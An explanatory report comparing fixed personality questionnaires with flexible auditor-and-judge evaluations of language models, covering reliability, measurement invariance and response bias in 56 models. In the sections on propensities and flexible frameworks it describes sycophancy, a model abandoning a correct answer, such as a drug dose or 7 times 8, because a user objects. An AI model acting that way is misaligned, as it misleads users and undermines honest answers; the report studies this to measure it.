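# Comparing fixed psychometric scales with flexible cross-task evaluation of AI systems

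## Two ways to measure an AI system

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological characteristics that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, honesty or reasoning skill. A psychometrician writes a set of questions or tasks, scores the responses, and treats the score as evidence about the hidden characteristic. Researchers have recently applied this idea to AI systems in two broad ways. Some give the system a questionnaire written for people, with the same questions and scoring every time. Others start from a written description of a trait or ability and build new tests around it, using generated scenarios, simulated users or tasks from any domain. A person or another AI system then grades the results. The questionnaire is easy to repeat and comes with human scores for comparison, but its questions may mean little when a machine answers them. The newly built tests can get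 closer to what AI systems do in use, but they involve many more decisions that another researcher might make differently.

### How a language model takes a test

Most of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) is. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review of the field, write the calculation as

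$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers that training has adjusted. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, articles and websites. Post-training then adapts it to follow instructions and to behave as its developer wants. To produce a reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The *temperature* setting controls the pick. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same reply. At higher temperatures less probable tokens get more of a chance, and replies vary.

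A model's input is called the *prompt*. To give a model a questionnaire, a researcher puts into the prompt roughly what a person would read on paper: instructions, the answer scale and one *item*, meaning a single question, statement or scenario in a test. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, did this with an early model from OpenAI. Each prompt ended with the cue "Response:", and GPT-3 continued the text, usually with a number. They ran 60 personality items at eleven temperatures from 0.0 to 1.0, and collected 100 replies per item at every temperature above zero. They discarded 1.73% of the personality replies, mainly because GPT-3 had written text instead of a number, such as a sentence about not panicking in an emergency. The answers also changed with temperature. When asked its age, GPT-3 gave 33 at temperature 0 and an average of 25.6 at temperature 1.0.

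It is possible to score a model without sampling a reply at all. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the prompt tells the model to respond with a single digit from 1 to 5 and puts each item in the form "I see myself as someone who…". The researchers then read off the probability of each digit and compare agreement with disagreement, leaving out the midpoint:

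$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_4 + p_5}{p_1 + p_2}$$

If a model assigns 60% probability to 4 or 5 and 20% to 1 or 2, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. A model that leans towards disagreement gets a negative score. Reading probabilities and collecting replies can give different results, as Ye and colleagues report for tests of language processing. The choice between them is therefore part of the *test setup*, which is everything around the items that can change a score: prompt wording, language, tools, sampling settings and model version.

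### Why measure traits as well as abilities

An *ability* is what a system can do. AI developers usually measure abilities with *benchmarks*, sets of tasks with known right answers. A *propensity* is what a system systematically tends to do. A model may be able to state the correct dose of a drug and still agree with a user who has it wrong. Researchers call this kind of agreement *sycophancy*. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) treats it as a distinct, measurable trait that a high accuracy score can conceal.

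Such tendencies matter for practical reasons. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, cite the everyday usability of models, the risk of harmful choices, and the growing number of studies that use models in place of human participants. Questionnaires are an attractive way to measure these tendencies because they take few resources to run. But as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, they are useful only if the answers reliably predict the model's later behavior.

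None of this requires that a model have feelings or a character in the human sense. Psychometricians use the word *construct* for the trait, tendency or ability a test is meant to measure. Ye and colleagues use it for systematic patterns in a language model's output and make no claim about an underlying psychological state.

### Fixed scales

A *fixed scale* is a questionnaire whose items, answer options and scoring rule stay the same for every respondent. Personality scales mostly rely on *self-report*, the respondent's answers to questions about itself. On these scales, agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item indicates more of the trait, and agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item indicates less.

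In this example, a four-item scale measures neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and distress, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Before averaging, the scorer turns each reverse-keyed answer $x$ into $6 - x$, so a 5 becomes a 1. The items "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are examples from Meyer and colleagues; the other two items and all the answers are made up.

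| Item | Keying | Model A answers | Model A scores | Model B answers | Model B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about things | forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I get upset easily | forward | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I keep my cool | reverse | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| I stay relaxed under pressure | reverse | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | | | **4.0** | | **3.0** |

Model A looks fairly neurotic, and its answers are consistent. Model B agrees with every item, including items that contradict each other, so its score is the exact midpoint. Its answers show a *response bias*, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. Without the two reverse-keyed items, Model A would average 3.5 and Model B 4.0, so Model B would look more neurotic merely because it agrees with everything. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024)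 therefore required reversed items when choosing a questionnaire for GPT-3, to check whether the pattern of answers was arbitrary.

### Flexible frameworks

A *flexible framework* is an evaluation procedure that keeps a definition or a rubric (a written guide to what each score means) but can change the tasks, scenarios or domains it covers. For sycophancy, the definition might be that a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. An *auditor model* uses this definition to write a scenario in which a student insists, with growing irritation, that 7 times 8 is 54. The *target model*, the one under test, replies over several turns. A *judge model* then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5 against the rubric. The auditor can later write scenarios about tax law or faulty code under the same definition.

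One argument for flexible evaluation is that people do not use AI systems one isolated question at a time. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin grant that fixed item sets and stable scoring rules support reproducibility, but object that they poorly capture a conversation in which earlier statements build expectations and a user may become increasingly invested. Another argument is that fresh scenarios avoid *contamination*. Famous questionnaires have been on the internet for years, so a model's training data may include the items and discussions of how to score them.

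However, a scenario newly written by a model may have little to do with the construct, or may mix in something else, whereas psychologists chose the items of an established scale after long trials on people. Ye and colleagues observe that researchers rarely check whether newly written items cover what they should. Free-form replies are also harder to score in a standard way than a digit from 1 to 5.

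### Four layers that can be fixed or flexible

Few evaluations are entirely fixed or entirely flexible, because each of four layers can be either: the definition of the construct, the items, the administration (how the items reach the model and in what setting) and the scoring. A team can put a standard questionnaire into thirty different prompts, which keeps the items fixed but makes the administration flexible. Another team can have a model generate a thousand scenarios, then fix the list and give it to every system tested.

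The table places six cases on these four layers, and each case has its own section later. The four-layer division is this report's own, though Ye and colleagues sort the literature similarly, by test format, source of items, prompting strategy and scoring. In the table, a *situational judgement test* presents a scenario with possible courses of action, each indicating more or less of a trait. A *demand level* is how much of an ability a task requires, rated using a written rubric.

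| Case | Definition | Items | Administration | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard personality questionnaire | Fixed | Fixed | Mostly fixed; the text around each item can vary | Fixed |
| Forward- and reverse-keyed items in 56 models (Meyer and colleagues) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Questionnaire answers set beside behaviour (Kocielnik and colleagues) | Fixed | Partly flexible: a standard questionnaire, and items written for each behaviour | Varied on purpose | Fixed |
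| Questionnaire items rewritten as situational judgement tests | Fixed | New, then frozen | Fixed | Fixed key |
| Audits by an auditor model | Written down, open to new traits | Flexible | Flexible; can adapt to the target's replies | Rubric, applied by a judge model |
| Rubrics for demand levels | Fixed | Flexible: any task | Flexible | Rubric, applied by a rater |

The definition column hardly changes from row to row. Even the most adaptable procedures include a written definition of what they measure, because without one there would be no reason to put results from different scenarios on the same scale. The two approaches differ mainly in their items and in who or what does the scoring.

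### Reliability, reproducibility and validity

*Reliability* is how far scores from one test agree with each other across its items, its repetitions or its raters. For agreement across items the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. With $k$ items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents (after reversing the reverse-keyed items) and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. Suppose four items each have a variance of 1. If they are unrelated, the total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 0. If every pair correlates at 0.5, the total has a variance of 10 and alpha is 0.8. A high alpha means that the items rise and fall together. It does not reveal why they do. Meyer and colleagues stress that a response bias can make items move together just as a shared trait would, when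 the scale lacks items that set the two against each other.

The formula also needs a set of respondents, and it is not obvious what counts as a respondent when testing language models. A researcher can treat each of many models as a respondent. Alternatively, as Ye and colleagues describe, the researcher can prompt a single model in many ways, for instance with different role descriptions, and treat the outputs as a population. In the first case, alpha measures whether the items are consistent with one another across models, and in the second, across the roles that one model can play.

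When people or judge models give the scores, the relevant form of reliability is *inter-rater agreement*, which is how closely independent raters' scores match. Researchers usually report it as a coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If two raters give the same verdict on 80 of 100 conversations, and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, one common coefficient is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6.

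*Reproducibility* is whether another team gets the same result when it repeats the procedure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) includes this under reliability, but it is useful to separate the two for AI systems. A test can give consistent scores for a week in one laboratory and different scores elsewhere, because nobody published the exact prompt or because the developer has since updated the model.

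A test is *valid* if the evidence supports reading its score as a measure of the construct. For Chollet, this means the test's makers should be able to state its assumptions and predictions.

A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high shows how these ideas differ. If a woman who weighs 70 kg steps on it ten times and sees 75 each time, the scale is reliable. If her husband and son both read the display as 75, they have perfect inter-rater agreement. If a neighbour borrows the scale, weighs her again and gets 75, the result is reproducible. But 75 kg is still the wrong weight. Because the scale's error is the same for everybody, it still ranks the family correctly and registers a loss of 2 kg. The bias in Model B's answers is worse because Model A does not share it, and an error that differs between respondents can put them in the wrong order.

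### The respondent's bias and the rater's

Subjective bias can enter a measurement at two points. One is the respondent, who may distort the answers before anyone scores them. Forms of this distortion include response bias and *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Ye and colleagues cite work in which language models described themselves as more extraverted and less neurotic than they otherwise would, as job applicants might.

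Rater bias enters later, when the responses are scored. A strict examiner marks everyone down, and a judge model may favour long replies or replies that resemble its own. A questionnaire with numbered answers needs no rater because the scoring is arithmetic, but any distortion in the answers carries through to the score. A flexible framework can observe what a model does instead of relying on its self-report, but a person or a judge model must then decide whether the behaviour counts as sycophancy. Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI researchers rarely used human judges because human review was expensive, impossible to automate and subjective. Judge models have since made grading cheap and automatic, but it is still subjective.

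### From intelligence tests to personality questionnaires

The proposal to give human tests to machines is almost as old as AI. Chollet dates it to 1964, and around the same time Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, suggested building a single program to take a standard intelligence test. Bringsjord and Schimanski took up the idea in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2003) and called it *psychometric AI*. *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011) describes the aim as "at least solid performance on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability", including tests of creativity and mechanical skill.

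*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003, tailored to kinds of IQ test question they had seen beforehand. Its scores on twelve IQ tests ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged about 96, close to the human average of 100. Sanghi and Dowe were clear that the program was not intelligent. They had worked out how to solve the questions, and the program carried out their solutions. Its scores therefore meant almost nothing, although the same scores would be meaningful for a person who had not prepared in this way.

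One response was to stop treating human tests as the standard. *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014) proposed a discipline that would measure abilities in any intelligent system, including animals and machines. The proposal has a precedent, because psychometricians already use different tests for the same ability depending on the kind of subject, as *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) points out.

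ANALOGY could solve only geometric analogies, but a language model can take any questionnaire that fits in a prompt, whether about personality or reasoning. Studies that gave language models such tests began to appear in 2022. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) cites one on estimating the personality of language models and another on whether GPT-3 is a psychopath. Miotto and colleagues, also in 2022, found that GPT-3's personality scores resembled those of human samples. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) cautioned that tests developed for humans may be neither reliable nor valid for AI systems, even those trained on vast amounts of human text, and called for new tests built on psychometric principles. Some researchers have since written such tests, but Ye and colleagues found that those who adapt structured human tests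 commonly keep the original items and only reformat them as prompts.

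## Giving language models a standard personality questionnaire

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for using human questionnaires on language models. The team, led by Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, gave two standard personality questionnaires to 18 models and checked the answers the way psychologists check a new test. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in 2025. In *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Cambridge Judge Business School called it the first scientifically validated framework of its kind for popular chatbots.

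Both questionnaires measure the *Big Five*, a widely used set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists arrived at these five by collecting the words people use to describe one another and working out which descriptions go together. For example, people whose friends describe them as talkative also tend to be described as energetic and assertive, and extraversion is the name for what those descriptions share. The main questionnaire in the study, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 items. The second, the Big Five Inventory (BFI), has 44 and comes from a different research tradition. If both work, a respondent who scores high on extraversion in one should also score high on it in the other.

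### Turning one model into 1,250 respondents

Calculating alpha requires respondents whose answers differ, so Serapio-García and colleagues created the variation themselves. They prompted each model to respond in a way that matched one of 50 short biographies from an existing set of dialogues. One biography describes somebody who loves mushroom ravioli, works in an animal shelter and has never met their father. They combined the biographies with five phrases for introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

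Every simulated respondent answered all 419 items from the two questionnaires and 11 short scales for characteristics that correlate with personality in people, such as aggression and creativity. The team put each item in a separate prompt, so no answer could influence the next, and recorded the answer option the model gave the highest probability.

The models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The most recent, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about the method than about any current chatbot.

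### Reliability and agreement between questionnaires

The table gives results for seven of the 18 models. Base models have only been pre-trained, while instruction-tuned models have also been trained to follow instructions. The last two columns compare scores on the IPIP-NEO with scores on the BFI. For a good test, these correlations should be high for the same trait and clearly lower for different traits.

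| Model | Type | Alpha across the five traits | Average correlation, same trait | Average correlation, different traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 13B | Base | 0.00 to 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
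| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Base models failed regardless of size. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones did better, and the best reached reliabilities that would be considered high for a human test. The results in the last column are less reassuring. Serapio-García and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. GPT-4o and both Flan-PaLM models in the table met this requirement, but Llama 2-Chat 13B did not. Even for GPT-4o, though, supposedly separate traits correlated at 0.42 on average.

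The team also tested whether questionnaire scores matched the personality shown in the models' writing. Each prompt asked for a trait at one of nine levels, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. The largest model in each of four families answered the questionnaire and wrote social media updates under the same prompts, and a separate tool estimated personality from the updates. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

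That comparison is biased in favor of the models. A prompt that asks for extreme extraversion should raise both the questionnaire score and the number of cheerful posts about parties, so a high correlation shows that the model follows the same instruction in two formats. The people in the earlier research received no such instruction and differed from one another by ordinary amounts.

### Five claimed advantages

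Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, argue that standard questionnaires can serve as diagnostic tools for language models, because the text that models learn from contains traces of the personalities and values of the people who wrote it. The usual practical arguments for fixed scales are low cost, human norms, a known theory, comparable scores and no need for a rater. The study by Serapio-García and colleagues supports some of these arguments more strongly than others.

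The IPIP-NEO is free to use, needs no new items, and takes only 300 short prompts to give once. Checking whether the scores mean anything took far more work, at 523,750 responses per model. Testers need to check each model separately, because Mistral 7B Instruct failed on the same items that GPT-4o handled well.

Human norms are also plentiful. For the same 300 items, Meyer and colleagues use reference data from 20,993 people. Serapio-García and colleagues used human research mainly to identify patterns, such as agreeable people tending to be less aggressive, which the larger instruction-tuned models they tested reproduced. Placing a model at the 80th percentile of human agreeableness would also require an answer to mean the same thing from a model as from a person.

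The check against known theory was the most useful of the five, because the theory made predictions that could fail. In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the corresponding correlations were 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59, while base models mostly failed such checks. But these checks only compare answers on one questionnaire with answers on another, so a model trained on a lot of text about conscientious people could pass them without behaving conscientiously in any task.

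Within a single large model, the BFI and IPIP-NEO questionnaires ranked the simulated respondents in much the same order. Comparisons between models depended more on which questionnaire was used. The median BFI score for agreeableness rose from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89 across the three sizes of Flan-PaLM, but on the IPIP-NEO only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably with size.

A questionnaire can be scored without raters, but checking the score against what a model does requires them, which is why the social media experiment depended on a text-rating tool. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used two models to grade open-ended answers to short real-life scenarios, and the two graders agreed well, with a coefficient of 0.86. Mixtral 8x7B, one of the models tested, scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the BFI but 5 out of 5 in the scenario.

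### Why the same score may mean something else

The main objection concerns *factor structure*, the pattern of which items rise and fall together. Psychologists explain such patterns with a small number of unobserved *factors*. With two factors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the answer to item $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_{i1}w_1 + \lambda_{i2}w_2 + \varepsilon_i$$

where the *loadings* $\lambda$ give the strength of the link between the item and each factor, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. On a good Big Five questionnaire, each item loads heavily on its own trait and hardly at all on the other four.

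Suppose a short questionnaire has two items for agreeableness and two for conscientiousness. Suppose also that people's answers follow two unrelated factors, while models' answers all follow one, perhaps a tendency to describe oneself favourably.

| Item | People: agreeableness factor | People: conscientiousness factor | Models: single factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am kind to almost everyone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
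| I care how others feel | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| I finish what I start | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| I keep things in order | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With standardised answers, the two agreeableness items correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in both groups, so each two-item scale has the same alpha, 0.78. The groups differ only in the correlations between scales, since kindness and finishing things are uncorrelated in people but correlate at 0.64 in models. We can therefore learn about a person's orderliness from a high conscientiousness score, but in a model that score adds nothing to what we learned from the agreeableness score.

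The example violates *measurement invariance*, the requirement that a test should work the same way in every group that takes it. In symbols, the distribution of answers $x$ given a trait level $w$ must not depend on the group $v$:

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

Researchers test measurement invariance in steps. *Configural* invariance requires the same items to group together in both groups, and *metric* invariance also requires equal loadings. *Scalar* invariance further requires equally conscientious respondents from the two groups to give the same answers on average. If people typically answered 3 to "I keep things in order" and equally tidy models typically answered 4, researchers could not use the groups' average scores to tell which was tidier.

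Tom Sühr and colleagues, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, looked for the human structure in answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, and prompted each model with 100 different personas. None of the models produced the five clean groups of items that appear in human data, although GPT-4 came closest. The team then measured how well the human structure, in which each trait divides into three narrower parts, reproduced the correlations among the answers. On the comparative fit index they used, 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. These are the averages over the five traits when each model could see its earlier answers:

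| Respondents | Alpha | Fit of the human structure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 had higher alphas than people, but their answers fit the expected structure far worse. People's answers also missed the usual minimum for fit, but they reached it or came very close once the analysis allowed for a general tendency to agree with items. For the models, the same analysis did not converge. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha should not count as evidence of reliability until researchers have checked the structure behind it.

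Their evidence is also limited, since it comes from three models from 2023, one questionnaire, and a fairly small sample for an analysis of 60 items. Serapio-García and colleagues ran an exploratory version of the same check on the IPIP-NEO and got a better result for their best models. More than 72% of the items loaded on the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They gave this analysis little weight, partly because reusing 50 biographies in 25 wordings each did not produce enough random variation between respondents. That concern is reasonable, but it also applies to the alphas and the correlations between questionnaires, which come from the same 1,250 respondents.

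### Whose personality is it?

Newer models given much richer personas come closer to the human structure. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about real people, including their earlier survey answers, and asked the models to answer as those people would. In one of two datasets, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five expected groups of items however much information it received, while other models did so only with some kinds of input. Still, no comparison between people and their simulated twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings.

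If a future model passed all of these tests, its answers as an animal-shelter worker would show that it knows how traits go together in people. This ability would be valuable to a social scientist who wants simulated survey participants. But a company that wants to know how its customer-service chatbot will treat an angry caller needs to know the model's propensities when nobody has told it to be a shelter worker. Differences among 1,250 characters are weak evidence of those propensities.

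The alternative is to drop the personas and treat each model as one respondent, but the human trait structure then fits poorly. In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, much as in the invented example above. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The team also found that the original human items did not suit language models, although adapted items could. "I am the life of the party" is an obvious example of an unsuitable item.

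Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, went beyond the Big Five and gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in scores across questionnaires on subjects including empathy, mindfulness and emotion regulation. It partly reflected how readily a model attributed feelings and bodily experiences to itself, and partly how socially desirable the items were. Two models from the same developer could differ widely on this dimension, with GPT-5.4 scoring 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scoring −10.34, the lowest of all. A low empathy score from GPT-5.4-Pro might therefore come from a general reluctance to claim an inner life. Meyer and colleagues instead trace much of the variation between models to response bias, but under either explanation the score does not measure the trait named on the questionnaire.

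### Stable answers without personas

A model's answers can still be consistent. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the BFI in 2,500 settings, combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of answer label and two answer orders. About 3% of the results (77) were outliers. The standard deviation for each trait was 0.3 or 0.4 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in a large human sample. Scores also stayed level in tests repeated every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, across two versions of the model.

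Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Aren't Human* that other studies have found scores more sensitive to the prompt. The human comparison also favors the model, because it compares one model's variation across prompts with the differences between many people. One person's scores on repeated BFI tests would also vary less than the scores of many different people.

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) again found coherent profiles in more recent models. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression*, they gave 11 questionnaires to 22 models, with three runs at each temperature setting. Scores on the BFI-2 and another general personality questionnaire were very stable, and alpha on the BFI-2 ranged from 0.749 to 0.885. Scores for anxiety and depression varied more, as they do in people. Eighteen of the models had raised scores on a scale designed to detect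 respondents who present themselves too favourably.

The team acknowledge that the validity of such scores for language models remains uncertain and that the profiles may reflect common patterns of language. They did not check the scores against behaviour, they tested only in Russian, and their comparison of chatbots with regular users involved just 15 people.

The answers may also have been consistent partly because each prompt contained a whole questionnaire, so a model could make later answers fit earlier ones. In some of their explanations, the models mentioned avoiding contradictions. When Sühr and colleagues tested Llama 2, the average alpha was 0.85 with a fresh prompt for every item and 0.94 when the model could see its earlier answers.

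## What reverse-keyed items reveal in 56 models

A model that agrees with almost everything gives stable and consistent answers, so it can pass many reliability tests, but reverse-keyed items can expose this tendency. Meyer and colleagues used them to look for response bias in 56 language models and concluded that response bias explains most of the differences between the models' scores.

Earlier evidence pointed the same way. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr and colleagues gave three models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and found that the models often agreed with items describing extraversion and also with items describing introversion. The team recoded the reverse-keyed answers and subtracted their average from the average for forward-keyed items. The difference averaged close to zero in a sample of about a million people, but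 it was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Three models were too few to show how much of the variation between models this tendency to agree explains.

Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent. Forty-six were *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The researchers presented each item in a fresh prompt at temperature 0, using the same wording that people had received.

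The team gave the models 29 *instruments*, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO, with answers from 20,993 people for comparison. The other 24 came from a set of risk-taking tests that 1,507 people had completed. Of these, 21 were self-report scales on subjects such as impulsivity, and three were tasks that involve choosing between gambles.

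### Separating trait from bias

The method starts from an equation for the answer that respondent $i$ gives to item $j$:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias $b_i$ is positive for a respondent who tends to agree and negative for one who tends to disagree. The last term is noise.

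Over many items the noise averages out. The respondent's mean answer is then $\theta_i + b_i$ on forward-keyed items and $2m - \theta_i + b_i$ on reverse-keyed items, before any recoding. The bias raises or lowers both means together, while the trait moves them in opposite directions. Half the difference between the means therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \frac{\bar R_{f,i} - \bar R_{r,i}}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b_i = \frac{\bar R_{f,i} + \bar R_{r,i}}{2} - m$$

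Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of a neuroticism scale and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, slightly above the midpoint, and its bias towards agreement is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. It would look very neurotic if scored only on the forward-keyed items, at 4.2, but calm if scored only on the recoded reverse-keyed items, at 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

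In general, if a proportion $p$ of the items are reverse-keyed, the equation gives an expected score of $\theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$. For this model:

| Reverse-keyed items | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| 25% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 2.7 |
| All | 2.2 |

A researcher could therefore make the same model look anxious or calm by choosing which items to include, without changing any of its answers. Only a balanced scale, with half its items reverse-keyed, cancels the bias. Meyer and colleagues coined the term *response orthogonality* for the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. This proportion reaches its highest useful value when the scale is balanced.

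The same reasoning shows what drives the differences within a whole group. If trait and bias vary independently across respondents, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, the covariance between the forward and reverse means is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. Ignoring the small amount of noise left in each mean, the correlation between them is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

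and rearranging this gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

If respondents differed only in the trait, those with higher forward means would have lower reverse means, so the correlation between the two means would be −1 and the bias share would be zero. If they differed only in bias, the correlation would be +1 and the bias share would be 100%.

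### People and models show opposite patterns

The IPIP-NEO suits this test because 40% to 60% of the items on each scale are reverse-keyed. The table gives the correlation between forward and reverse means. Its last column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to every item.

| Trait | 20,993 people | All 56 models | 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
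| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

For neuroticism, the correlation is −0.82 in people, which gives a bias share of 9%, and +0.68 in models, which gives 84%. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

The exact percentages for models are uncertain. For agreeableness, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.42 to 0.75, which corresponds to bias shares of 71% to 88%. The interval also treats the models as independent, although some are different sizes of the same system and probably share much of their training. But the signs are opposite for all five traits, and a larger sample is unlikely to change that.

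Another possible explanation is that models misread negation, which is common in reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only reverse-keyed items without negation, and the correlations changed by no more than 0.08.

The bias also differs from *acquiescence*, the human habit of agreeing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect in people. Some models lean towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar split in yes/no questions, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Training models to please users is therefore an unlikely explanation on its own, since it should push them all towards agreement.

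### Consistent answers without a shared trait

A strong response bias can produce a high Cronbach's alpha. Suppose trait differences between models account for 9% of the variance in answers to each item, bias for 51% and noise for 40%. Two forward-keyed items share both the trait and the bias, so they correlate at 0.09 + 0.51 = 0.60. After recoding, a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item still share the trait, but the bias raises one score and lowers the other, so they correlate at 0.09 − 0.51 = −0.42.

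A scale of four forward-keyed items would have an alpha of 0.86, which most psychologists would consider good. If two of the four items are reverse-keyed, only two of the six pairs have matching keys. The average correlation falls to −0.08 and alpha to −0.42, even though the models and their habits are the same.

The real results were similar. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha dropped as low as −0.52 on one of the gambling tasks. Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on one-sided instruments and more consistent on balanced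 ones.

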